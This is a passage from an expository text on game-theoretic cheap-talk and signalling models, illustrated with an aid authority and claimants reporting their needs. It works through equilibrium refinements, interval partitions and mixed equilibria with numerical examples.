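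Farrell acknowledged that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. According to Sobel's 2007 lecture slides on cheap talk, credible neologisms typically destroy all equilibria. Lai and Lim note that this happens in the leading example of Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper.

Zeng argues that the test is too demanding because it accounts for one type's reason to reveal itself but not for the other type's reaction. Joseph Stiglitz made a similar objection to the intuitive criterion. If the authority revises its belief about who sends the new report, it should also revise its belief about who still sends the old one. In the example with b = 0.6, the sentence "my need is 1" looks credible only if a blank form still brings 0.3.

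Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel proposed a milder test in 2008. An equilibrium passes if the lowest type does at least as well as she would if the authority knew her type. In Crawford and Sobel's model some equilibrium always passes, and under a regularity condition only the most informative one does. But the test is less helpful in the two-need game. With b = 0.4, an individual with need 0 prefers the 0.3 she gets under babbling to the 0 she would get if the authority knew her need, so babbling passes along with separation. Babbling fails only if b is below 0.15.

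Zeng's own criterion, *persuasiveness*, compares two complete equilibria. Equilibrium A is more persuasive than equilibrium B if some report that individuals send in A meets two conditions. First, some type that sends the report must strictly prefer A to B. Second, any other types that send it may prefer B at first, but they must have reason to follow once the types that prefer A have moved, because staying behind would then reveal too much about them.

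In the two-need game with b = 0.4, separation is more persuasive than babbling because only individuals with need 1 say "my need is 1" under separation, and they prefer separation to babbling. Babbling is not more persuasive than separation, because even if individuals with need 0 wanted to go back to babbling, those with need 1 could keep identifying themselves and getting 1, so they would have no reason to follow. When b = 0.6, babbling is the only possible outcome and is therefore selected, whereas Farrell's test would have rejected it.

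Zeng proves that persuasiveness selects a unique outcome in a class of signalling games with costly signals, which includes Spence's. For cheap talk, Zeng offers only three examples, each a game with two types, and the criterion gives sensible answers in all three. It does not select a unique equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model. In some other signalling games its ranking is circular, with each equilibrium more persuasive than the next and the last more persuasive than the first. Persuasiveness therefore supports honest reporting in the simple case, but it isn't yet a general theory of which free reports an authority will believe.

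### Learning to be honest

All these tests assume that people reason carefully about one another, but they could instead learn from experience. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms took David Lewis's signalling model and replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Senders and receivers then adjust their habits according to the results, and may or may not develop a shared code.

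*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies learning rules that repeatedly shift probability towards choices that currently yield higher payoffs. An equilibrium is *strict* if every type has a single best report and the authority has a single best response to each report. The paper's main theorem is that two standard families of learning rules converge to a strict equilibrium that uses every available report, provided they start close enough to it.

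The theorem covers games with equal numbers of types, reports and responses. It applies to the two-need game if the authority can give only 0 or 1 and individuals can say only "my need is 0" or "my need is 1". Honest reporting is then a strict equilibrium whenever b is below 1/2. Babbling is not strict if the authority responds the same way to every report, since no report is better than any other.

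This guarantee is local. Sahitaj and colleagues also have a global result, but it requires each type to prefer the truthful report whatever the authority does in response. That condition can't hold in cheap talk, where individuals care only about the response.

In one of their simulated games, an honest code and a reversed code were both equilibria, and individuals earned 4 under the first and 2 under the second. Every run settled on one of the two codes, and which one depended on where the run started. Another game had free reports and two types of individuals who wanted the same response, as in the claims office. From random starting points, 82 to 98 percent of runs, depending on the learning rule, ended with all individuals sending the same report.

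The starting point also matters in the two-need game when the authority can give any amount of aid. Let b = 0.4 again, and suppose that everyone with need 1 is honest while a share x of those with need 0 overclaim. If the authority has learned how common overclaiming is, it responds to "my need is 1" with aid of

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

If x is 5 percent, the aid is about 0.90. Overclaimers get 0.5 more than the 0.4 they wanted, while honesty would have left them 0.4 short, so they return to honesty. If x is 20 percent, the aid is 0.68. Overclaimers now get 0.28 too much, which is better than being 0.4 short, so more people join them. As they do, the aid falls further, until everybody says "my need is 1" and gets 0.3. The dividing line between these two outcomes is an x of about 11 percent.

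The same incentives can sustain either honesty or overclaiming, depending on how common overclaiming is at the start. Once everybody says "my need is 1", the sentence is no longer a neologism, and people who do have need 1 must find another way to say so. By Farrell's test, a new phrase would be credible, because those with need 0 still don't want aid of 1. But the authority would have to take the new phrase literally when it first appeared, and it may not do so after learning to discount the old one.

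## Partial pooling by grouping: when reports are true but vague

In the two-need game, the only lie available was a big one, and individuals with a small bias didn't want to tell it. But need usually comes in degrees, so a claimant can exaggerate by just the amount she wants. Crawford and Sobel modelled this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Nobody in their model reveals her exact need, but claimants can still truthfully say which of a few ranges it falls in.

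Need t can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Losses are still squared, the claimant still wants t + b, and the authority gives her the average need of everyone who sends the same report.

### Why exact figures fail

Suppose b is 0.05 and the authority believes whatever figure it reads. A claimant with need 0.40 would write 0.45 and get what she wants. If the authority learned that everybody adds 0.05 and began subtracting it, she would write 0.50.

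In a separating equilibrium, each claimant gets aid equal to her need, t. But she would most like to get t + b, and she could do so by sending the report of someone whose need is b higher. So no code for the reports can reveal every claimant's exact need if b is above 0, however small.

This problem may not appear when the list of possible needs is short, because honest reporting is then still an equilibrium for any bias up to half the gap between neighbouring needs. In an example from Wolitzky, the needs are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the limit is 1/8, and the bias of 3/16 is too large for fully honest reporting.

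### Why claimants sort into ranges

Suppose that in some equilibrium one report brings aid a and another brings a larger amount, a′. A claimant with need t picks whichever amount is closer to t + b, and is indifferent at the need t\* for which t\* + b is halfway between a and a′. Everyone below t\* prefers a and everyone above it prefers a′, so the needs of people who get the same aid form an interval.

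The number of intervals is limited because all amounts of aid lie between 0 and 1 and neighbouring amounts must be at least 2b apart. Everyone who gets a has a need of at most t\*, so a, their average need, is also at most t\*. The point halfway between a and a′ is t\* + b, which is at least b above a, so a′ is at least 2b above a. Sobel's lecture slides give a similar argument for more general payoffs, which works as long as the gap between what the two sides want never shrinks to zero.

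### How wide the ranges are

Take the claimant whose need lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the lower one of width w and the upper one of width w′. The authority gives the midpoint of whichever range she reports, which is either w/2 below her need or w′/2 above it. She wants b above it. She must be indifferent, since otherwise people just across the boundary would also want to switch, so

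w/2 + b = w′/2 − b, which gives w′ = w + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below. With N ranges, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The lowest range must have a positive width, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so claimants can use at most three. With three ranges, the width of the lowest is 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.133.

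| Need | Share of claimants | Aid | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 13% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 33% | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 53% | 0.733 | 0.267 |

A claimant with need 0.467 wants 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.300 and 0.733.

The authority's expected loss is the variance of need that remains after it reads the report. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, give the formula, which in the present notation is

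1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the uncertainty added because they are unequal. With three ranges and b = 0.05, the total is about 0.016, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, with no report. Vague reports therefore remove about four-fifths of the authority's uncertainty.

High claims are the least informative because everybody is tempted to exaggerate upwards. The authority can't punish someone who claims a range above her true one, so the only deterrent is that she would get too much. This works only if the midpoint of the higher range, which is what she would get, is well above what she wants, so the higher range has to be wide. Someone with hardly any need can therefore describe it quite precisely, while someone in desperate need sends the same report as people with half as much need.

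### How bias affects what the authority learns

| Bias b | Most ranges | Width of the top range | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.087 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Even a small bias makes reports much less detailed. If claimants want only 0.01 too much, the top range still covers more than a quarter of the scale. The bias has less effect on the authority's loss, which is roughly b/3 when the bias b is small.

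Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling is left, because two ranges would have to differ in width by at least 1, the length of the whole scale. The same limit follows from individual incentives. Someone who set herself apart as having no need would get nothing, while staying with everyone else would bring her about 0.5. If she wants 0.25 or more, she has no reason to speak up.

This limit applies to a single report. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) show in *Straight Talk* that a longer exchange, in which both sides talk before the authority decides, improves on a single report for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. An interview might therefore yield some information from claimants whose forms would yield none. Cai and Wang (2006) found in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* that reports in the laboratory also carry less information as interests diverge, though people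 reveal more than the theory predicts.

The bias can depend on what the individual knows. Kishishita and Tsujita study an employee who reports on a project to a manager and wants a more ambitious assignment than the manager does, especially if her potential is high. In one of their examples, the bias is about 0.07 for an employee with low potential and 0.27 for one with high potential. If neither side knows her potential, the bias is 0.17 and her reports fall into two ranges. If the firm assesses her potential and tells both of them the result, a low-potential employee's reports fall into three ranges, while a high-potential employee's reports convey no information. The manager's average remaining uncertainty about the project, measured as variance, rises from 0.049 to 0.052.

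In this example the firm still gains, because knowing the employee's potential improves the assignment by more than the vaguer reports harm it. Kishishita and Tsujita find that withholding some or all of the assessment can be better when the conflict of interest is moderate. Withholding doesn't help when the conflict is small, because reports stay informative anyway, or when it is large, because reports would be uninformative either way.

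### What this means for a form

A form with a few broad categories can get true answers where a request for an exact figure can't, but only if the categories are correctly sized, which means they can't all be equally wide.

Suppose b is 0.05 and a form divides the scale into thirds. At first the authority gives the midpoint of whichever bracket the claimant ticks. Someone with need 0.30 wants 0.35. Ticking the correct bracket would get her 0.167 and ticking the next one up would get her 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so she overclaims. So does everyone else within 0.05 of the top of the two lower brackets. The authority then notices that people who tick the upper two brackets need less, on average, than the midpoints, and cuts their aid, which makes overclaiming attractive to still more people. If both sides keep adjusting, the levels of need at which claimants switch brackets fall from 0.333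 and 0.667 to 0.133 and 0.467, where they stop.

By then 40 percent of claimants tick a box whose label is false. If the authority had printed the lines at 0.133 and 0.467 to begin with, it would have learned exactly as much, and every claimant would have told the truth.

Adding a fourth box wouldn't help. Claimants with no need want 0.05, which is closer to the 0.067 they would get from the next box up than to the nothing they would get from the bottom one, so nobody would use the bottom box. A blank space for an exact figure wouldn't help either, since everyone in the top range could write "0.9" and the authority would have to read that as "somewhere above 0.467".

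To choose the right lines, the authority must know b, which the model assumes is the same for everybody. A real office could only estimate b, but if claimants want more than they should get, the brackets should be narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, whatever the exact value of b.

### Which equilibrium to expect

With b = 0.05, claimants could use three ranges, two, or just one, which is babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that an equilibrium exists for every number of ranges up to the maximum. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some statements in their general proof, but the theorem still holds.

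One reason to expect three ranges is that both sides would choose them in advance. The authority's expected loss is the remaining variance, V. The claimant's expected loss is V + b², because the authority's errors average to zero and her bias adds a constant. So before she knows her need, she also wants V to be as small as possible, and V falls with each range that claimants can add.

But people fill in forms after they know their needs, and by then they disagree about which equilibrium is better, as they did in the two-need game. Under babbling everybody gets 0.5, which is exactly what someone with need 0.45 wants, whereas with three ranges she would get 0.3. In this example, claimants with needs between 0.35 and about 0.57, more than a fifth of the total, would prefer babbling. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, therefore don't consider the ranking by average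 payoffs a compelling reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

Their own test, the milder one mentioned earlier, is called *no incentive to separate*, or NITS. It concerns only the lowest type, and requires that

u(0, a\*) ≥ u(0, a(0)),

where a\* is what she gets in the equilibrium and a(0) is what she would get if the authority knew that her need was 0.

With quadratic losses and evenly spread needs, the claimant with no need wants b. In equilibrium she gets w/2, where w is the width of the lowest range, and she would get 0 if she revealed herself. She has no wish to reveal herself if w/2 ≤ 2b, or w ≤ 4b. If w > 4b, the equation for the widths gives 1 > 4Nb + 2N(N − 1)b = 2N(N + 1)b, which is exactly the condition for N + 1 ranges to be possible. An equilibrium therefore fails whenever a more detailed one exists, and only the most detailed one passes.

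| Ranges (b = 0.05) | Lowest range | Remaining variance | Aid to a claimant with no need | Would she rather reveal herself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 to 0.133 | 0.016 | 0.067 | no |

It may seem odd that a claimant would want to admit to having no need. She wants a little more than she should get, but babbling gives her ten times what she wants. (In a claims office where more is always better she would never admit it, so babbling satisfies NITS there.)

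### Why the lowest type matters

The simplest argument for NITS is that claimants normally want to look needier than they are, so an authority has no obvious reason to doubt one who says "I need nothing." Farrell's stricter test of new messages also rejects any equilibrium that fails NITS.

Chen and colleagues also consider what happens if claimants can prove that their need is no greater than it is. Claimants often can. Someone with savings can show a bank statement, for example, whereas someone without savings can't easily prove she has no other account. Such proof creates no new equilibria and eliminates the ones that fail NITS, since the claimant with no need would use it to separate herself from her group. Proof that need is at least as great as claimed would work like the certificate in the claims office. The neediest would use it first, then the next neediest, until the authority knew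 everyone's need.

Two further arguments add a little honesty to the model. In one, a few claimants always tell the exact truth and a few officials always believe what they read. Suppose an equilibrium of this game fails NITS. The claimant with no need must then be writing "0" along with many needier people, since otherwise she could switch to "0" and get the response to an honest zero. But then some slightly higher figure would suit her better, because both the credulous and the sceptical officials would respond to it with an amount closer to what she wants, so the equilibrium breaks down. As the honest and credulous people become rarer, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy NITS. In the other argument, everybody is strategic but loses a little by misreporting, and the equilibria again approach ones that satisfy NITS as this loss shrinks to zero. Larger losses lead to inflated claims.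 In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik finds that when individuals can destroy some of their own money, a class of equilibria also converges to the most informative one as the amount they can destroy goes to zero.

Both honesty arguments consider only equilibria in which needier claimants never send lower reports, and the one about lying costs also requires that higher reports never bring less aid. Chen and colleagues show that without any such restriction, in a version with finitely many types, reports and responses, adding a few honest and credulous people does not rule out any equilibrium. They don't know what happens with lying costs. A taste for honesty therefore supports the most informative equilibrium only among people who already use the scale in its natural order. The argument depends partly on this assumption about language, which seems reasonable for a form written in a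 common language.

More than one equilibrium can satisfy NITS. Suppose needs of 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely and b is below 1/4. In one equilibrium all claimants reveal their need, and in another only those with no need do, while the other two types send the same report. Both satisfy NITS because the lowest type reveals herself in each.

Chen and colleagues give another case from biology, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a young animal signals its condition to a relative that can give it a resource. The young animal benefits from the resource unless its condition is very good, but the relative prefers to give it only when the young animal's condition is poorer than that. The type that nobody wants to imitate is now the healthiest one, so NITS applies there. Suppose the animals' relatedness is one half, the relative's fitness falls from 1 to 0.73 if it gives up the resource, and the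 young animal's condition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, every young animal whose condition is below 0.865 begs and gets the resource. In another, the relative ignores all begging and keeps the resource. The healthiest animal gets nothing in either equilibrium, as it would if the relative knew its condition, so both satisfy NITS.

In other games it isn't clear who the lowest type is. If people with little need overstate it and people with great need understate it, nobody wants to be taken for either extreme, so both extremes are candidates for the lowest type.

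### Other distributions and other biases

The rule that each range is 4b wider than the last depends on quadratic losses, evenly spread needs and a constant bias. Under much more general payoffs, claimants still group into intervals, and those on the boundaries are still indifferent. But the widths of the ranges change, and the prior now matters, which it did not for full separation. In Wolitzky's example with four possible needs, claimants can truthfully say whether their need is in the lower or upper pair if needs of 1/4 and 3/4 are more common than the other two, but not if all four are equally likely.

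Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, works out an approximation for small biases. If the bias is constant and f(t) describes how common each need is, the range around need t has a squared width of roughly

8b × ∫₀ᵗ f(s)^(2/3) ds / f(t)^(2/3).

When needs are evenly spread, this simplifies to 8bt. For b = 0.01, the formula gives a width of 0.264 for the top range, while the true width is 0.263.

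Great need is probably rarer than slight need in most populations, and the formula implies that this makes high claims even vaguer. If f falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1, the ranges around a need of 0.75 are about a third wider than with evenly spread needs. Most people in any range are then closer to its lower end than its upper end, so the authority responds with less than the midpoint, which is further from what claimants want. If high needs are more common, the effect reverses and the ranges are more equal in width.

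Dilmé also lets the bias vary with need. Reducing it by the same proportion for everyone always improves communication, but reducing it for only some people can make communication worse. Suppose patients with mild pain overstate it and patients with severe pain understate it. Overstatement makes the ranges wider as pain increases from mild, and understatement makes them narrower again towards the severe end, because a patient who wants less treatment than the doctor would give doesn't need a wide range above her to keep her from exaggerating. If severe patients become somewhat more candid while mild ones keep exaggerating, the ranges narrow more slowly, and the doctor learns less about the patients with the worst pain.

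## Partial pooling by mixing: when some lie and some do not

In Crawford and Sobel's model, people with the same need send the same report, and the authority stays uncertain because people with similar needs send it too. Reports can also be partly informative when people with the same need send different reports, so that some honest people and some liars send the same one.

### A third equilibrium with two needs

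In the two-need game, as before, 30 percent of individuals have need 1, the rest have need 0, and everyone wants 0.4 more aid than the authority would give if it knew their need. Besides separation and babbling, the game has a third, partially pooling equilibrium, in which everyone with need 1 says so and some people with need 0 also claim need 1.

People with need 0 will split between the two reports only if both suit them equally well. Nobody else says "my need is 0", so that report brings no aid, which is 0.4 less than they want. The other report must therefore bring 0.4 more than they want, or 0.8. Since the authority gives the expected need, its posterior after "my need is 1" has to be 0.8. If a share x of the people with need 0 overclaim, Bayes' rule gives

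0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.8,

so x is about 0.107, or 75 liars among every 700 people with need 0. Individuals with need 1 want 1.4 and would rather have 0.8 than nothing, so they strictly prefer to tell the truth. Only one type is indifferent.

| Equilibrium | Aid after "my need is 1" | Loss with need 0 | Loss with need 1 | Authority's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
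| Mixing (11% of need 0 lie) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Babbling | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.21 |

The liars gain nothing compared with separation. The people with need 1 lose because the authority now discounts their report, and the authority also loses.

For other values of the bias b, the aid after "my need is 1" must be 2b. That aid would be 0.3 if everyone with need 0 lied and 1 if none of them did, so mixing is possible when b is between 0.15 and 0.5. A larger bias goes with less lying. At b = 0.2, 64 percent of the people with need 0 overclaim, compared with 11 percent at b = 0.4. This is because people who want more aid are deterred only by a larger excess, and the authority gives more after "my need is 1" only if fewer people overclaim.

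### Who does the lying?

A 0.107 probability of lying can describe one person or a population. Each individual with need 0 might choose her report at random, lying about one time in nine, or 75 of the 700 might always lie while the other 625 never do. As in the claims office, which of these is true makes no difference to the authority.

The first reading is hard to take literally, since people seldom decide at random what to write on a form. The second doesn't explain why the share of liars should be exactly the one that keeps everyone with need 0 indifferent. John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1973, and *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) applies it to games of this kind. In his account, people differ slightly in ways that others can't see, and each does what she strictly prefers, so their choices look random to an outsider.

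Suppose, for example, that biases are spread evenly between 0.39 and 0.41, and that the authority can't tell who has which. In equilibrium, people with need 0 lie if their bias is above about 0.408, which is true of just under 10 percent of them, and everyone else is honest. The report "my need is 1" gets a response of about 0.816. Hardly anyone is indifferent between lying and being honest any more. As the spread of biases shrinks, the share of people with need 0 who lie approaches 10.7 percent.

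Even so, people are unlikely to end up in this equilibrium. The 11 percent of liars is the dividing line found earlier for people who learn from experience, so lying dies out if slightly fewer people lie and spreads if slightly more do. The equilibrium also fails Farrell's test, because only people with need 1 would want to use a new way of saying "my need really is 1".

### Asking for the better programme

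Mixing matters more under transparent motives, where honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose an authority runs two training programmes. Half of the claimants are suited to programme 1 and half to programme 2, and each knows which. But they all value programme 2 at 2, programme 1 at 1 and a refusal at 0, whichever programme suits them. This adapts the leading example in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), in which a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms.

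The authority's payoffs can be 4 for a suitable placement, 0 for an unsuitable one and 3 for a refusal, as in the same example in *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023). If a programme suits the claimant with probability μ, granting it has an expected payoff of 4μ, so the authority grants it only if μ is at least 3/4. Without reports, μ is 1/2, so the authority refuses everybody.

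If all claimants were honest, the authority would place each of them correctly, and those suited to programme 1 would start asking for programme 2. With only two possible responses, the authority could then learn nothing useful from the reports, as in the claims office. With a third response, two reports can lead to different results that are worth the same to a claimant.

Suppose that only people suited to programme 1 ask for it. The authority then knows that it suits them and grants it, so this report is worth 1. Asking for programme 2 must also be worth 1, which means that the authority grants programme 2 half the time and refuses otherwise. It is willing to toss a coin only if it is indifferent, so its posterior after a request for programme 2 must be exactly 3/4. If everyone suited to programme 2 asks for it, along with a share q of the others, that posterior is

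0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q).

This equals 3/4 when q is 1/3, so a third of the people suited to programme 1 ask for programme 2. With 1,200 claimants, the outcome is as follows.

| | Ask for 1 | Ask for 2 | Get programme 1 | Get programme 2 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 suited to programme 1 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 suited to programme 2 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

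Every claimant has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0 under babbling. The authority's average payoff rises from 3 to about 3.33, though it would be 4 if the authority knew everyone's type. All of its gain comes from the 400 people who ask for programme 1. It would do just as well to refuse the other 800, but if it did, nobody would ask for programme 2.

### How lying makes a report credible

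If all claimants reported honestly, the authority would grant every request for programme 2, so requesting it would be worth more than making the modest report. The authority can't commit to granting fewer requests, because it decides after reading them and would grant programme 2 whenever it was sure that it suited the claimant. The 200 false requests make the report less informative, leaving the authority just doubtful enough to be willing to refuse. The chance of refusal lowers the value of requesting programme 2 until it is worth no more than the modest report. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by "degrading self-serving information".

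Their general theorem starts from any way of reporting, even one that individuals would not stick to. Let s be the value to the individual of the worst outcome that any report brings her. If s is at least as much as she would get without communication, some equilibrium gives her s whichever report she sends. The construction makes each better report less informative until the authority is willing to give a response worth only s. In the example, the worst outcome under full honesty is programme 1, so s is 1.

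The converse of the theorem also holds, so an individual can't expect more than s in equilibrium unless some way of reporting gives her more than s after every report. In the example, no way of reporting can guarantee more than 1. The authority's posteriors average to its prior, so at least one report must leave the probability of being suited to programme 2 at 1/2 or less, and the best a claimant can get after that report is programme 1.

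The result has a geometric form. Let v(μ) be the most a claimant can get from the authority's best responses when the authority puts probability μ on her being suited to programme 2. Here v is 1 up to μ = 1/4, drops to 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and is 2 from 3/4 upwards. A function is *quasiconcave* if it has no dips, meaning that between any two points it never falls below the lower of them. The *quasiconcave envelope* of v is the lowest function without dips that is nowhere below v. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that its height at the prior is the most an individual can get in any equilibrium. For two types and a prior p, Arieli and colleagues write this height as

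min { max v(μ) over μ ≤ p, max v(μ) over μ ≥ p }.

At p = 1/2 the two maxima are 1 and 2, so the envelope's value is 1. The envelope raises the dip in the middle to the height of the lower of the two sides.

Claimants would do better still if they could commit in advance to a pattern of reporting. With the same third of false requests, the authority could then grant every request for programme 2, since it is indifferent, and claimants would average 5/3. Without that commitment, everybody would ask for programme 2 if the authority always granted it. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when types and responses are finite in number, then for almost every prior, individuals either already get the best outcome the authority would ever give them or would gain from being able to commit.

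### More programmes

The same method works with a longer list. Suppose there are five programmes, each costing the authority 0.7 per place. A claimant's benefit from each programme is a separate random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1, which only she knows. The authority wants the benefit to exceed the cost. Claimants value the programmes at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, regardless of their benefit.

A programme's average benefit is only 0.5, so without reports the authority refuses everybody. If claimants named the better of programmes 4 and 5, its average benefit would be 0.67, which is still too little. The best of programmes 3, 4 and 5 has an average benefit of 0.75, which is enough. But if claimants always named the best of the three, the authority would grant every request, and everybody would then name programme 5.

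In the claimants' best equilibrium, they name the best of the three programmes with probability 0.8 and otherwise pick one at random. The average benefit of the named programme is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the authority is indifferent. It always grants programme 3, grants programme 4 three times in four and grants programme 5 three times in five, so each request is worth 3. These numbers follow from a formula in Lipnowski and Ravid. The pattern suggests that an outsider would see such an authority turn down the most popular requests most often, even though it thinks them no less deserving than the others.

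### Ranking one's own needs

People can also trade one claim against another without randomising. Suppose each individual has a need for housing help and a need for care, which are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The authority gives help in each area equal to the need it expects, and the individual wants as much total help as possible. She can credibly say which need is greater, but not how great either one is.

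If she says "housing", the authority expects her housing need to be 2/3 and her care need 1/3. If she says "care", it expects the reverse. She gets 1 in total either way, so she has no reason to lie. The authority's uncertainty about each need, measured as variance, falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) proves that some influential comparison exists whenever an individual has information in at least two dimensions, the authority responds with its expectation in each, and her preferences over those responses are continuous, known and independent of her type. She does not have to care equally about both dimensions. If she values housing help four times as much as care, the simple ranking fails because saying "housing" would bring her 3 and saying "care" only 2, but the authority can ask for a different comparison.

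To find it, we can draw all possible pairs of needs as a square, with housing along the bottom and care up the side. We then draw a line through the centre and ask which side of it she is on. If we rotate the line through half a turn, the two answers swap places, so whichever was better at the start is worse at the end. At some angle in between, they must be equally good.

In this example, "yes" and "no" are equally good for her when the question is whether her care need exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times her housing need. A "yes" brings her 0.44 for housing and 0.74 for care, and a "no" brings 0.56 and 0.26. Both are worth 2.5 to her. The authority learns a lot about her care need and very little about her housing need, because even a small change in housing help matters a lot to her.

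If she values each kind of help in proportion to its amount, more detailed comparisons can reveal still more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if she has N needs, she can reveal almost everything in N − 1 dimensions. The remaining dimension is the total of her needs, weighted by how much she cares about each, and the authority never revises its estimate of that total. So it can learn how to divide the help among her needs, but not whether she should get more help than other people.

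Whether she gains from ranking her needs depends on her tastes. In the equal-weights example she gets a total of 1 with or without the ranking. Someone who cares only about the area where she gets more help would get 2/3 there instead of 1/2, while someone who cares only about the area where she gets less would drop from 1/2 to 1/3. The second person would still have no reason to lie once the authority expected a ranking, but she would prefer not to be asked for one.

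### The objection from exact indifference

In the mixed equilibrium with two needs, people with need 1 strictly prefer telling the truth, but under transparent motives nobody strictly prefers it. The 600 people suited to programme 2 would do equally well by asking for programme 1, yet the equilibrium requires all of them to ask for programme 2. The person who ranks her needs honestly would do just as well by reversing the ranking.

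*The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria* (Diehl and Kuzmics, 2014) turns this into a serious objection. Preferences in the paper still don't depend on type, but the authority is slightly unsure what those preferences are. In the ranking example, each individual might value care x times as much as housing, where x is spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.01 and only she knows it. Everyone with x above 1 then says "care" and everyone with x below 1 says "housing", whatever their needs. Since the reports reveal only people's tastes, the authority ignores them. The paper proves that in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, only the babbling equilibrium is robust to this kind of uncertainty.

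Barton extends the result to games with finitely many types and responses, including the game with two programmes. Suppose claimants value programme 2 at slightly different amounts around 2, and these amounts are unrelated to which programme suits them. Those who value it most will ask for it. They come equally from both types, so the posterior stays at 1/2 after either request, and the authority refuses everybody. Harsanyi's defence of mixed strategies therefore fails here, although it worked in the two-need game, where small differences in taste determined which people with need 0 lied but could not make anyone with need 1 lie.

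Chakraborty and Harbaugh had checked their result against other kinds of uncertainty. Influential reports survive if there are only a few possible preferences and more dimensions of need than preferences, or if one preference is much more likely than all the others. They also show that when preferences depend on type but come close to not doing so, the gain from misreporting approaches zero. The gain is tiny in the ranking example too: someone with x = 1.01 gets only about 0.003 more by saying "care" when her housing need is greater. A slight dislike of lying could outweigh that. Diehl and Kuzmics themselves find that small lying costs make some influential equilibria robust to uncertain preferences, while removing others. (Lying costs can also cause mixing of their own.)

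### When people lean slightly towards the right response

Steg and colleagues change the preferences in another way, by letting individuals' payoffs depend slightly on their type. There are two types and no uncertainty about the payoffs. Only equilibria equivalent to babbling survive every such change. But they call an equilibrium robust if, arbitrarily close to the original payoffs, there is a whole region of altered payoffs with an equilibrium near the old one. By this standard, the equilibrium that is best for individuals always has a robust version.

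The programme example shows why. It has many equilibria besides the one described above. In one family, a quarter of each type ask for the programme that doesn't suit them, so the posteriors are 1/4 and 3/4. The authority grants requests for programme 1 with probability g and requests for programme 2 with probability g/2, where g can be anything from 0 to 1. Claimants get g on average, and the authority does no better than under babbling.

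Both types use both reports in these equilibria, so both must be indifferent between them. Suppose those suited to programme 1 value programme 2 at 1.98 times programme 1, while those suited to programme 2 value it at 2.02 times programme 1. Then no pair of grant probabilities makes both types indifferent unless both probabilities are zero. Steg and colleagues show that the equilibria in which claimants receive a grant with probability strictly between 0 and 1 disappear.

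The equilibrium worth 1 still exists, because only people suited to programme 1 use both reports. The authority keeps them indifferent by granting programme 2 with probability 1/1.98, or about 0.505. Asking for programme 2 is then worth 1.02 to people suited to it, so they now do better by being honest.

The equilibrium depends on who values programme 2 slightly more. If it were those suited to programme 1, the authority would have to grant programme 2 with probability 0.495. Asking for programme 2 would then be worth only 0.98 to the people it suits, who would ask for programme 1 instead, so the equilibrium would no longer hold. Barton proves more generally that if individuals have transparent motives except for a slight wish to make the authority worse off, every response they get is one the authority could have chosen without any reports.

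Barton also allows payoffs both to depend on type and to vary privately. An equilibrium can be drawn as a graph with a point for each type and each report, and a link from each type to every report it sends. Under fairly general conditions, the equilibrium survives some range of small changes exactly when the graph has no closed loop. The best programme equilibrium has three links and no loop, while in the others both types send both reports, so the four links form a loop.

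This lets us again read mixing as shares of a population. Suppose people suited to programme 1 value programme 2 at between 1.97 and 1.99, people suited to programme 2 value it at between 2.01 and 2.03, and the authority can't observe these values. It grants requests for programme 2 with probability 0.504. Among people suited to programme 1, the third who value programme 2 most then ask for it, as does everyone suited to programme 2. No claimant has to choose at random, and hardly any are indifferent.

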